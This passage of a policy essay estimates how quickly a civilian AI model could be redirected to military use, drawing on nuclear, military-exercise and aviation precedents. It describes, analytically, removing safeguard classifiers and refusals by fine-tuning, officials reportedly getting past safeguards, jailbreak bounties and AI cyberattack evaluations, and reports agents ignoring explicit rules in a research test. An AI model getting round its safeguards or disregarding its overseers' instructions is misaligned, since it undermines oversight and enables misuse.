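For separated plutonium, the usable warning is therefore negative even before subtracting the time needed to respond. These figures are worst cases, because inspectors might arrive the day after the diversion and the conversion times assume the state is fully prepared. However, a state planning a diversion could start just after the inspectors left. The agency may also accept longer detection goals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

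Wohlstetter thought better inspection could not solve this problem, because a state need not divert anything until the last moment. Under the rules of the 1970s, it could lawfully separate plutonium, study bomb design and test the non-nuclear parts. In the extreme case, it could come "within hours of a bomb" without clearly breaking an agreement. Wohlstetter estimated that converting plutonium oxide to metal could take up to a week, in a laboratory costing about $1.4 million. A state could also accumulate plutonium in good faith and decide later to build a weapon.

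Some in the nuclear industry replied that plutonium from power reactors contains too much of the isotope plutonium-240 to make a reliable weapon. Wohlstetter answered with wartime figures for the Nagasaki design. Extra plutonium-240 makes the bomb more likely to go off early and release less energy, but even the weakest likely explosion would have been equivalent to around 1,000 tons of TNT. Wohlstetter wanted the rules changed to forbid activities too close to making a bomb to allow any warning.

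### A law about warning

The US Congress adopted part of this reasoning in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, without permanently banning reprocessing. The United States had supplied much of the world's reactor fuel and kept a right to approve its reprocessing. The U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements* requires officials considering a request that involves a new reprocessing plant to judge whether approval would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the other state could turn the material into an explosive.

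The "timely warning" standard is stricter than the IAEA's. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg 2019) says that the agency aims at "timely detection", or detection within the conversion time, and does not consider timely warning its job. An inspector who discovered a diversion on the last day before the metal was ready would meet the agency's goal but leave other governments no time to act.

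People soon disagreed about what the American standard measured. Leonard Weiss, an aide to Senator John Glenn, a principal sponsor of the law, concluded that the standard was essentially technical and so depended on how quickly a country could convert the material. The Reagan administration read it more broadly when it proposed to give Japan consent for the life of a new agreement, about thirty years, including for plants Japan had not yet built. Its finding on timely warning also considered political and trade indicators. Greenberg objects that the law already required officials to weigh such indicators when they judged the general risk, so the words "timely warning" would add nothing on this reading. The objection seems right as a matter of law. The administration was in effect predicting that Japan would not want a bomb, rather than estimating how much warning others would get if it did.

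The GAO, Congress's auditing office, concluded in 1988 that the agreement did not meet the standard. The Senate nevertheless voted 53 to 30 against a motion to block it. In 1996 the United States gave similar long-term consent to Euratom, the European nuclear community.

### Japan's reply

For decades Japan has had the means to convert its civilian nuclear programme to weapons use quickly, and it has not built a weapon. By the end of 2025 it owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, 9.9 tonnes of this was in Japan and the rest was in Britain and France. The IAEA counts 8 kg as one bomb's worth, so the plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for more than 1,200 bombs.

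Few declarations of civilian use are as detailed as Japan's for plutonium. Japan has published its holdings since 1994 and has a policy of keeping no plutonium without a specific purpose, according to Japan's Cabinet Office (2025). All its nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards (Cabinet Office, *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan*, 2026). Japan has nonetheless been slow to put the plutonium to its declared use. It adopted a policy of reducing the stockpile in 2018, but the stockpile shrank by less than 3 per cent over the next seven years, from 45.7 tonnes at the end of 2018 (The Japan Times, 2019). The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected the country to use none in the year to March 2026.

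Japan's record is good evidence against the idea that countries build whatever they can build quickly. Wohlstetter did not hold that idea, and listed earlier forecasts that had proved wrong, including one from around 1960 that as many as ten new nuclear powers would emerge within five years. Wohlstetter wrote that political will mattered more than technical skill and that alliances had weakened the demand for bombs. Japan's American security guarantee probably explains more of its restraint than its published accounts do.

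The record doesn't show that anyone would get much warning if Japan decided to use its civilian nuclear program for weapons. India did use Canadian and American help meant for peaceful purposes to make a nuclear explosive, and it described its 1974 test of the device as peaceful.

### Exercises that became invasions

An army on exercise has already done most of the slow work of preparing an attack. It has called up reservists, moved tanks and ammunition forward and set up its headquarters. Neighbours can see the tanks, but they can't see an order to attack, and the troops may need only hours to begin once they receive it.

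On 1 October 1973 Egypt began a large, publicly announced exercise near the Suez Canal. It had held others that year, and in May Israel had partly mobilised, at considerable expense, for an attack that never came. In October, Israeli military intelligence judged war unlikely. Ashraf Marwan, a well-placed Egyptian source, warned Israel's foreign intelligence service early on 6 October, about ten hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Israel had planned on at least 48 hours' notice to mobilise its reserves, so the warning came about 38 hours too late. Egypt's earlier exercises had helped delay detection, because each one that ended peacefully made the next look more routine.

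No agreement obliged Egypt to notify Israel of its manoeuvres. European governments began to write such rules two years later, in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, and tightened them several times. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, a state must give 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 or more troops, and must admit observers to one with 13,000. The requirement gives neighbours time to ask questions and makes a large unannounced gathering of troops suspicious in itself. States may give shorter notice of an exercise if the troops taking part have had no advance warning.

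Russia and Belarus announced the exercise Allied Resolve in mid-January 2022, a little over three weeks before it began on 10 February. They said it was too small for the notification rules to apply, while NATO expected about 30,000 Russian combat troops in Belarus. Ukraine invoked a clause that requires a state to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours, and Russia did not answer. On 20 February, the day the exercise was due to end, Belarus announced that the troops would stay. Some of them advanced towards Kyiv on 24 February.

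The notification rules failed because Russia could classify its activities so that the rules didn't apply, and nobody could make it explain them. Even a full and punctual notice would have described the build-up as an exercise. But the 2022 invasion was less of a surprise than the 1973 attack, because American officials had warned of it since late 2021, based on intelligence about Russia's plans and the scale of the build-up. Many governments, including France's, doubted that President Putin would invade, and Ukraine ordered general mobilisation only on the day of the invasion. A detection delay therefore has to include the time a government takes to believe its evidence, which may be longer than the time it takes to collect it.

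The exercises are also a less clear example than plutonium of a declared use that could be switched quickly. Japan's declaration has been true throughout, as far as anyone knows. Egypt's and Russia's were misleading from the start because, although the troops really did exercise, Egypt's leaders had already decided on war and Russia's very probably had too.

### Airliners and bombers

When the League of Nations' disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, many people expected bombers to destroy cities in the first days of the next war. Delegates discussed abolishing bombers, but airliners could already carry heavy loads over long distances, and a national airline might be able to fit bomb racks to its fleet within days or even hours. Conversion became a greater worry the further disarmament went, because if every country scrapped its bombers, the one with the most airliners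 might have the strongest bombing force.

Airlines flew known types of aircraft on published routes, and rivals could count them. Rivals found it much harder to discover whether a manufacturer had designed the fuselage to accommodate a bomb bay, or whether the crews were practising navigation for the air force.

In the conference's first week, France proposed putting large civil aircraft under international control and heavy bombers at the League's disposal. In July the conference agreed in principle that civil aircraft above certain limits should be under an international regime. A British draft of March 1933 made the abolition of military aircraft depend on effective supervision of civil ones. Governments could not agree on who would run such a system or how it would affect their national airlines. Germany left the conference that October, and no controls on civil aviation followed.

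Germany then used airliner designs as bombers. The Junkers Ju 52, which first flew in 1932, served as an airliner and, in a version with bomb bays and gun positions, as one of the new German air force's early bombers. It bombed towns and ships in the Spanish Civil War, but it was slow and easy for modern fighters to shoot down, and the Heinkel He 111 soon took over most of the bombing. Germany had presented the Heinkel to the public in 1936 as a fast airliner, although its designers had also planned it as a bomber. The Focke-Wulf Condor, which was designed as an airliner and first flew in 1937, began attacking Atlantic shipping in 1940, but the fuselages of some converted aircraft broke on landing.

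Converting a single civil aircraft to military use could well have been quick, as the delegates feared. An effective bomber force took years to build because it also needed better aircraft, trained crews, airfields and bombs. Civil aviation helped Germany most by letting it train pilots and develop designs while the Treaty of Versailles still barred it from having an air force. A rival that watched only for bomb racks would have missed this training and design work.

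### Whether states limited the capability

In all three cases, states could do the slow work openly under a declared purpose. Japan separated its plutonium as fuel, Egypt massed its army for manoeuvres, and Germany trained aircrew for an airline. For a general-purpose AI model, pre-training could be the slow work done openly under a declared civilian purpose. A rival that measures its warning time from when the declared purpose changes will count only the short final step.

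When a declared use could be switched quickly, states often proposed limiting the capability itself instead of relying on the declaration. The American plan of 1946 would have taken dangerous nuclear plants out of national hands, and the French plan of 1932 would have done much the same with large aircraft, but neither took effect.

Limits on capability did take effect in a few places. The Allies limited the speed, altitude and load of German civil aircraft from 1922 to 1926. After the 1973 war, Egypt and Israel agreed to reduce their forces near the front. Their 1979 peace treaty allows Egypt only one division in the part of Sinai nearest the canal and almost no army near the Israeli border. Egypt can still hold exercises, but its army would have to cross much of the desert before it could attack, and Israel would see it coming. In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty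 capping their tanks, artillery and combat aircraft in Europe, partly to make surprise attack harder. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023.

In other cases, states kept the capability and relied on declarations or promises about its use. The Vienna Document relies mainly on declarations and inspections, even though troops on exercise can go to war within hours. In the Chicago Convention of 1944, states agreed not to use civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the convention, and they kept their national airlines. With plutonium, the United States blocked the capability in some countries and allowed it in another. Wohlstetter records that it successfully opposed French sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. A decade later, it gave Japan long-term consent to reprocess.

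The claim is therefore a fair description of what the worried governments proposed, but not of what they accepted. Japan is the clearest exception, but it is an awkward precedent for rival states because the government that chose to rely on Japan's declared use was Japan's closest ally.

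## Setting the threshold and naming who redirects the model

To estimate breakout time for an AI model, an analyst first has to choose the threshold that counts as breakout and say who is redirecting the model. For uranium, the threshold is the IAEA's significant quantity, and the actor is nearly always a government with its own enrichment plant. There is no agreed threshold for a general-purpose model, and people other than the government that declared it may be able to redirect it.

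### Looking for counterparts to uranium and centrifuges

The nuclear calculation depends on four quantities: the significant quantity, separative work, the stockpile and the number of centrifuges.

An AI counterpart to the significant quantity would be the amount of AI that makes a weapon possible. This amount is hard to define because the effect depends on how skilled the model is, how many copies run at once and for how long. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a useful test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute gave the model, made by the American company Anthropic, access to a simulated company network and directed it to take over. The model completed the 32-step attack, which would take a human an estimated 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a state running 1,000 copies, each making one attempt a day against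 a network like this, could expect 300 takeovers a day, the work of about 750 experts on eight-hour shifts. With ten copies it could expect three. The model is equally skilled in both cases, so a test of its skill would not reveal the difference.

The separative work needed for a bomb does not depend on which centrifuges a country uses. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computing used in training, but it doesn't convert into ability at a fixed rate, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, adds that since late 2024 models have been able to spend more computing on reasoning before they answer, and that many tasks that are impossible at low effort become possible with enough of it. An analyst could therefore know exactly how much computing a developer had used in training and still not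 know what the model could do.

A model's weights are the closest match for a stockpile of enriched uranium, since both are the result of slow work that a state can do openly. But a country that puts 49 kg of uranium into a bomb has 49 kg less in its stockpile, and inspectors can discover the loss by weighing the rest. Copying the weights leaves the original intact, so a state could use the model for several military tasks while still using it to plan railway freight as declared, and an inspector who visited the railway would find nothing missing.

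Chips are fairly similar to centrifuges because both are physical and countable, but they affect the estimate differently. More centrifuges give a country enough uranium sooner without changing how much it needs. More chips can let a less skilled model reach the threshold by giving it more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, a state needs 9 attempts to have at least a 95 per cent chance of succeeding once or more (1 − 0.7⁹ = 0.96). If the chance is 3 per cent, it needs 99. Attempts on a single real network would not be independent, because a failure might alert the defenders, but a state with many chips and many targets could manage with a mediocre model.

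Computing also affects how well each copy performs. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. At the prices in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), that many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many the model read and how many it wrote.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

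Some critics would drop the nuclear comparison altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary, argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. It also argues that AI's strategic value rises gradually, whereas even one old, crude bomb transforms a state's position. It accepts that chips come closest to a controllable input, but cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips into China and expects Chinese companies to catch up in chipmaking.

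Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, keep more of the analogy. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and an advanced model needs chips, so in both cases a few states control finite physical inputs. They otherwise see mostly differences. No special mode separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one, and once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop it spreading. However, they separate civilian and military nuclear technology too neatly when they describe reprocessing as unique to bomb-making and without a peaceful purpose, which is hard to square with Japan's use of it to make reactor fuel.

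Vaynman and Volpe draw a similar contrast in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), and again place AI in the arms control dead zone.

Most of this is an argument against copying nuclear institutions, such as an IAEA for AI or a cartel that controls exports. Someone could accept all of it and still subtract a rival's delays from a breakout time, which requires only a start, a finish and some way of timing the work in between. The point about gradual value is a bigger problem for that calculation, because without a sharp step like the first bomb, an analyst could put the finish almost anywhere. The analyst could instead set a separate threshold for each military task, but a single model would then have several breakout times, and a government may be tempted to quote whichever suits it.

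### Four redirections

A rival is likely to worry about four military uses of a civilian model: offensive cyber operations, intelligence analysis and planning support, weapons research, and control of weapons in the field. The thresholds below are suggestions, and a government might reasonably set them higher or lower. A rival usually cannot test the other state's model, but it can try these tasks on its own models of similar strength.

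| Redirection | A threshold that testers could check | Does it include fielding time? |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | The model takes over a test network with active defenders in at least 3 of 10 attempts | Little, if a small unit with its own programmers runs it |
| Intelligence analysis and planning support | The model matches the state's own analysts on 100 forecasts, and a headquarters uses its plans in an exercise | Yes |
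| Weapons research | In two working days, a team with the model produces a design that outside experts rate at least 7 out of 10 for feasibility and that would otherwise take three weeks | Little, but it leaves out building and testing the weapon |
| Control of weapons in the field | Under the model's control, a vehicle finds and follows a moving target while testers jam its radio link | Yes |

The cyber threshold includes active defenders because the AI Security Institute's test network had none. The network also lacked defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. An analyst should also specify the version of the model. In the institute's first published tests, Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. *Are Mythos'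 cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the version Anthropic gave its partners has since completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Intelligence analysis is fairly easy to test when it takes the form of forecasts, because they can be checked once the events have happened. Pruet and colleagues report that AI has become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. Military plans are harder to test because there is no set of correct answers to compare them with. A test might show that a plan has no obvious mistakes, but a headquarters has to work with the plan before anyone can tell whether it is useful.

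The threshold for weapons research borrows from an exercise that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5.2, a later model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Participants worked on scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, and most participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model would therefore meet the threshold's time requirement but not its feasibility requirement. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's own second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that it is unclear what score would have changed the decision. A threshold with no clear cutoff is of little use to a rival trying to estimate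 a breakout time.

There is less evidence on the control of weapons. Pruet and colleagues leave the late phase of targeting out of their paper because narrower systems do it, although they see general models taking over more specialised work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9 per cent on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6 per cent for the previous version. That large gain is weak evidence of how the model would handle a drone in bad weather with an enemy jamming its radio. A model that needs a data centre would also have to control the drone over a radio link or leave the flying to a smaller model on board.

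### Who redirects the model

Anthropic's latest release shows that a model's safeguards can depend on who uses it. On 9 November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, whose safeguards are looser.

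The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse and pass suspect requests to a weaker model. When Anthropic launched the first Fable and Mythos in June, more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions never triggered this fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. But in the company's cyber tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress.

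#### A state or company that holds the weights

Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the classifiers or change their settings. Anthropic has loosened its own classifiers more than once. In August it cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85 per cent because too many of the blocked requests were harmless (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In early tests Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests, though Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The model may also have learned in training to refuse some requests, but a holder can remove that by fine-tuning.

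A government whose companies hold the weights still needs their cooperation to redirect the model. Relations can be poor. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the Pentagon flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A warning estimate for such a government should include the time it would take to persuade or compel the company.

#### A state that buys access under contract

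A state that buys access depends on the provider, which decides what safeguards apply and may keep them light for a trusted customer. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic monitored the vetted partners who used the model, but its classifiers did not block their requests.

The provider, or its government, can also end the service. In June 2026, within four days of the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign access. Officials had reportedly found ways past the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after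 a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A foreign army that relied on either model would have lost it for more than two weeks. Its traffic would also have been on record, because Anthropic requires all traffic on models of this class to be retained for 30 days.

#### A state that uses another country's openly released weights

Once a state has downloaded a model's weights, the provider cannot withdraw them, and the state can remove the safeguards, as any other holder can. Klyman and Piliero write that in 2024 many models only a generation behind the best were free to download. According to AI Frontiers, such models may prove good enough for core military functions, including intelligence and logistics. If so, controlling a few leading companies would do little to limit these uses.

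Open release does give the rival one advantage, because the rival can download the same weights and measure how long the redirection takes. It would still have to guess what data and scaffold the other state was using.

#### An ordinary customer

An intelligence service posing as an ordinary customer faces the same full set of safeguards. It would need a jailbreak, a way of wording or arranging requests that gets past them. Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch misuse before it spreads.

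Even for this customer, the safeguards slow only some redirections. The classifiers that Anthropic described in June cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. Anthropic listed none for planning troop movements, analysing intelligence or steering a vehicle. Using the model for these tasks might break the company's rules, but would meet much less technical resistance than using it to plan a cyberattack.

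### When the civilian model already has the skill

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave access only to selected technology and cybersecurity organisations. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for limited release.

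Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find and repair software flaws, but an attacker could use the same ability to break in. The model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Anthropic attributes this ability to the model's "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". A DeepLearning.AI article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, goes further and states that the company did not train the model on security tasks. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the training data. Coding is also close to hacking, since good programmers spend much of their time looking for mistakes. The explanation is plausible for hacking, but it is weaker evidence that general training would produce skills less like coding, such as flying a drone.

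Outside evidence supports part of the claim about the model's ability. Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to thirteen months. These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them, because its partners had also spent far more on the search. The model found a single minor flaw in curl, one of the best-audited programs. Its advantage in exploiting flaws is clearer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 898 known flaws, with two hours for each and some standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

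Something similar happened in biology. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

Restricting one model does not keep cyberattack skills rare for long. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months. By November, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for most everyday work, scored 67.6 per cent on a cyberattack benchmark with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, a recent restricted model.

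A state that holds the weights of such a model may therefore not need to repurpose it. If the threshold is skill, the state had already reached it when it made the declaration, and breakout time is zero. The declaration could be true and still give no warning of a cyberattack. A threshold based on an actual operation leaves an interval to measure, because an attack takes more than skill. The AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview access to the network it attacked, whereas a real attacker has to get in and may need weeks of reconnaissance first.

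Other redirections usually require more work. The freight-planning model probably has much of the skill needed to plan troop movements, but the army still has to connect the model to the army's own data and test the plans it produces.

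## Timing the technical steps: prompts, fine-tuning, scaffolds and computing power

Engineers turning a freight-planning model into a troop-planning model would probably start with new instructions, because these take almost no effort to try. If the plans were poor, they could retrain the model, build new software around it or give it more computing power. Repurposing latency depends on which of these steps they need and how many attempts they make before one works.

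### New instructions

A prompt is text that the model reads before it answers. It can include the task, rules, worked examples and long reference documents. A new session starts without this material unless someone supplies it again.

A model can read the material in seconds. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays the work of coding agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long, multi-step tasks. The requests average about 27,000 tokens, and the longest reach 131,000, roughly the length of a 100,000-word manual. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, a system meets the slowest service level only if 95 per cent of replies begin within 10 seconds and three-quarters are generated at 30 tokens a second or more. At that speed, a 3,000-token plan takes 100 seconds to write, so an engineer could test dozens of prompts in a working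 day. The estimate of "within hours" is too cautious if the model already has the skill.

General models already know a good deal about military matters. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) contains 973 multiple-choice questions about American military doctrine and defence news. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, answered 92 per cent correctly without special training. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller general model, answered 77 per cent correctly, and 86 per cent after the researchers retrained it for defence. A state with a model as strong as GPT-5 would therefore have scored higher on this test by using that model unchanged than by retraining the smaller one. The comparison may favour GPT-5, because the researchers also used it to decide which questions to keep. A model that knows what doctrine prescribes for a river crossing may also be unable to plan one.

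A prompt helps much less with a skill that takes practice. Epoch AI built a benchmark around an obscure game, Earthborne Rangers, to see whether models that start weak improve as they play. If models could learn this way, testers would find it harder to rule out a dangerous ability before release, because a model might acquire it later through use. A state's breakout time would then depend partly on how fast its model learned from experience.

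Models also do not always follow instructions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and several days to answer it. The agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the final paper could be. A planning staff could rewrite its instructions in minutes and then spend days checking which ones the model followed.

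### Retraining the weights

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. For each training example, the software compares the model's answer with the desired one, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and nudges the weights to reduce it. The chips must store several extra numbers for every weight, so full fine-tuning needs far more memory than running the model.

Low-rank fine-tuning, often known as LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers. For a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, engineers might train two thin tables: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses:

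new table = W + (B × A)

W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 131,000, or 0.8 per cent as many. The engineers choose the width of A and B, called the rank, which is 16 here. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but takes more memory. Since A and B are stored in a separate file from the model, an owner can keep one file for freight and another for troops and attach whichever it needs.

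Fine-tuning can run on modest hardware. *Train the Trainers* (2026), a project on mental health support for soldiers on the battlefield, completed a low-rank fine-tuning run in 8 minutes and 14 seconds on a single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. Training needed only about 1 GB of memory beyond what the model took up. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) retrained a 12-billion-weight model to extract findings from radiology reports, and estimated that the job would fit on one consumer graphics card.

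A small set of examples can be enough to change how a model responds. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that improvements typically appear with 50 to 100 examples. If an officer needed ten minutes to write each one, 50 would take a little over eight hours.

Teaching a model a new field takes more material. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes two stages after pre-training. Mid-training adds knowledge of a field, such as the contents of a company's internal documents, and post-training draws out particular behaviour, such as following instructions. Fifty examples can achieve some of what post-training does, but little of what mid-training does.

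Two projects have tried to train small general models in military affairs. Park and colleagues used 107 million tokens of American doctrine and government documents, and 255,000 question-and-answer pairs that other models wrote from doctrine and a decade of defence news. In *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues retrained gpt-oss-20b, an openly released OpenAI model, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The table also includes three other projects, two of which, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) and *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), compared low-rank with full fine-tuning.

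| Project | What the model learned | Computing | What the computing covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Train the Trainers* | Psychiatric assessment | 8 minutes on one A100 | One run |
| *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* | Several tasks, including medicine and database queries | 2 to 6 hours on one chip | One run |
| *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* | Sorting safe prompts from unsafe ones | 109 hours of consumer graphics cards, for $88.60 | The whole rented-card project, including pilots |
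| Park and colleagues | Military doctrine and defence news | 166 hours of B200 chips | Four successive training stages |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | Infantry, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge | More than 40 full runs | The search for good settings |

The Korean team's 166 chip-hours took roughly 73 hours of running time. Even at $6 an hour for each B200, renting the chips would cost about $1,000. The model's score on the multiple-choice test rose from 72 to 86 per cent, but this overstates the gain from the defence training, because the 72 belongs to a raw model that had never been trained to answer questions. The ordinary question-answering version of the same model scored 77, so the defence training added about nine points.

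The first stage trained the model on the text of the documents, plus some general text to limit forgetting. It used only 4 of the 166 chip-hours but raised the model's score from 72 to 78.5 per cent, nearly half the total gain. The later stages trained the model to use this material, and their order mattered too. Lu warns that training on new knowledge can damage behaviour a model has already learned, and something similar happened here. Question-and-answer training lowered the model's average on general tests from 63.0 to 61.7, and a final stage, which trained it to prefer good answers to flawed ones, raised the average to 64.7.

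FitzGerald and colleagues report that EdgeRunner 20B matches or exceeds GPT-5 on most of their military tests. Across four sets of questions, each run at three levels of reasoning effort, EdgeRunner won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven. Some of the ties are weak evidence of equality. The cyber set had only 142 questions, and at medium effort EdgeRunner's error rate was 39 per cent higher than GPT-5's, but this still counted as a tie because the uncertainty was so large. The company that ran the tests also sells the model. Still, the wins on general military knowledge look reliable because they were measured on 5,000 questions, and the model kept nearly all its general skills.

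For some military tasks, a state that could redirect its best model in minutes might still spend weeks adapting a smaller one. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that an enemy can destroy a data centre or cut the connection to it, and that armed forces may not put classified material on public networks. A small retrained model can instead run on a laptop in a vehicle.

#### Compared with the original training

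Fine-tuning takes very little computing power compared with the model's original training. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. If each B200 chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the Korean team's 166 chip-hours came to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 1/800,000 of Grok 4's training.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the Korean model was small. If a frontier model used 100 times as many weights for each token, the same training would take about 16,600 chip-hours, which is still only about one part in 8,000 of Grok 4's training. A thousand chips could finish it in about 17 hours if they shared the work perfectly.

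An owner with plenty of chips could therefore plausibly complete a single training run "within hours" if the training material is ready to use. A state that holds the weights can usually train the model not to refuse, so refusals add little to the estimate.

### New software around the model

A good scaffold can help a model finish tasks it would fail in a single answer, for example by letting it search a database or hand parts of the job to other copies of itself.

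The idea that this could replace expensive training predates today's agents. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published improvements of five types: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. They compared the improvements by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to raise the score by the same amount. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computing power, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

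Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a fivefold gain equals about a year of growth in training computing power, and a twentyfold gain nearly two. But Davidson and colleagues drew on others' published results, from tests where each technique helped, so a state could not count on the same gain for an unfamiliar military task.

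Scaffolds still affect how well recent models perform. Import AI, a newsletter, describes a test in which models wrote software for Huawei's Ascend chips inside three ready-made scaffolds. Anthropic's Claude Code gave the best scores overall, while OpenAI's model did well in OpenAI's own Codex. An engineer can swap one ready-made scaffold for another in an afternoon, but may have to try several to find one that suits the model.

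A scaffold can add less when the model is already good. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 out of 100 on a test of command-line work in June 2026, so even a perfect scaffold could have added only 11.2 points. OpenAI also offers an "ultra mode" that delegates the work.

More running time can have a similar effect to a better scaffold. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI plots the model's results as curves, from low reasoning effort to high, because a single score would not show how much the extra reasoning adds. Mythos Preview also did better in the British cyber test when it was allowed to use more tokens. Changing the effort setting takes seconds, but the model then takes longer to run and costs more.

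The gain also depends on whether the software can identify a good answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40 per cent of independent attempts. If the scaffold runs five attempts and a checker reliably picks out a correct one, the success rate rises to 92 per cent (1 − 0.6⁵). A checker is easy to build for a cyberattack, because the program either breaks in or it doesn't. Nobody has a comparable checker for a plan to move a division, so if the planner produces five plans, the staff mostly have to judge them themselves.

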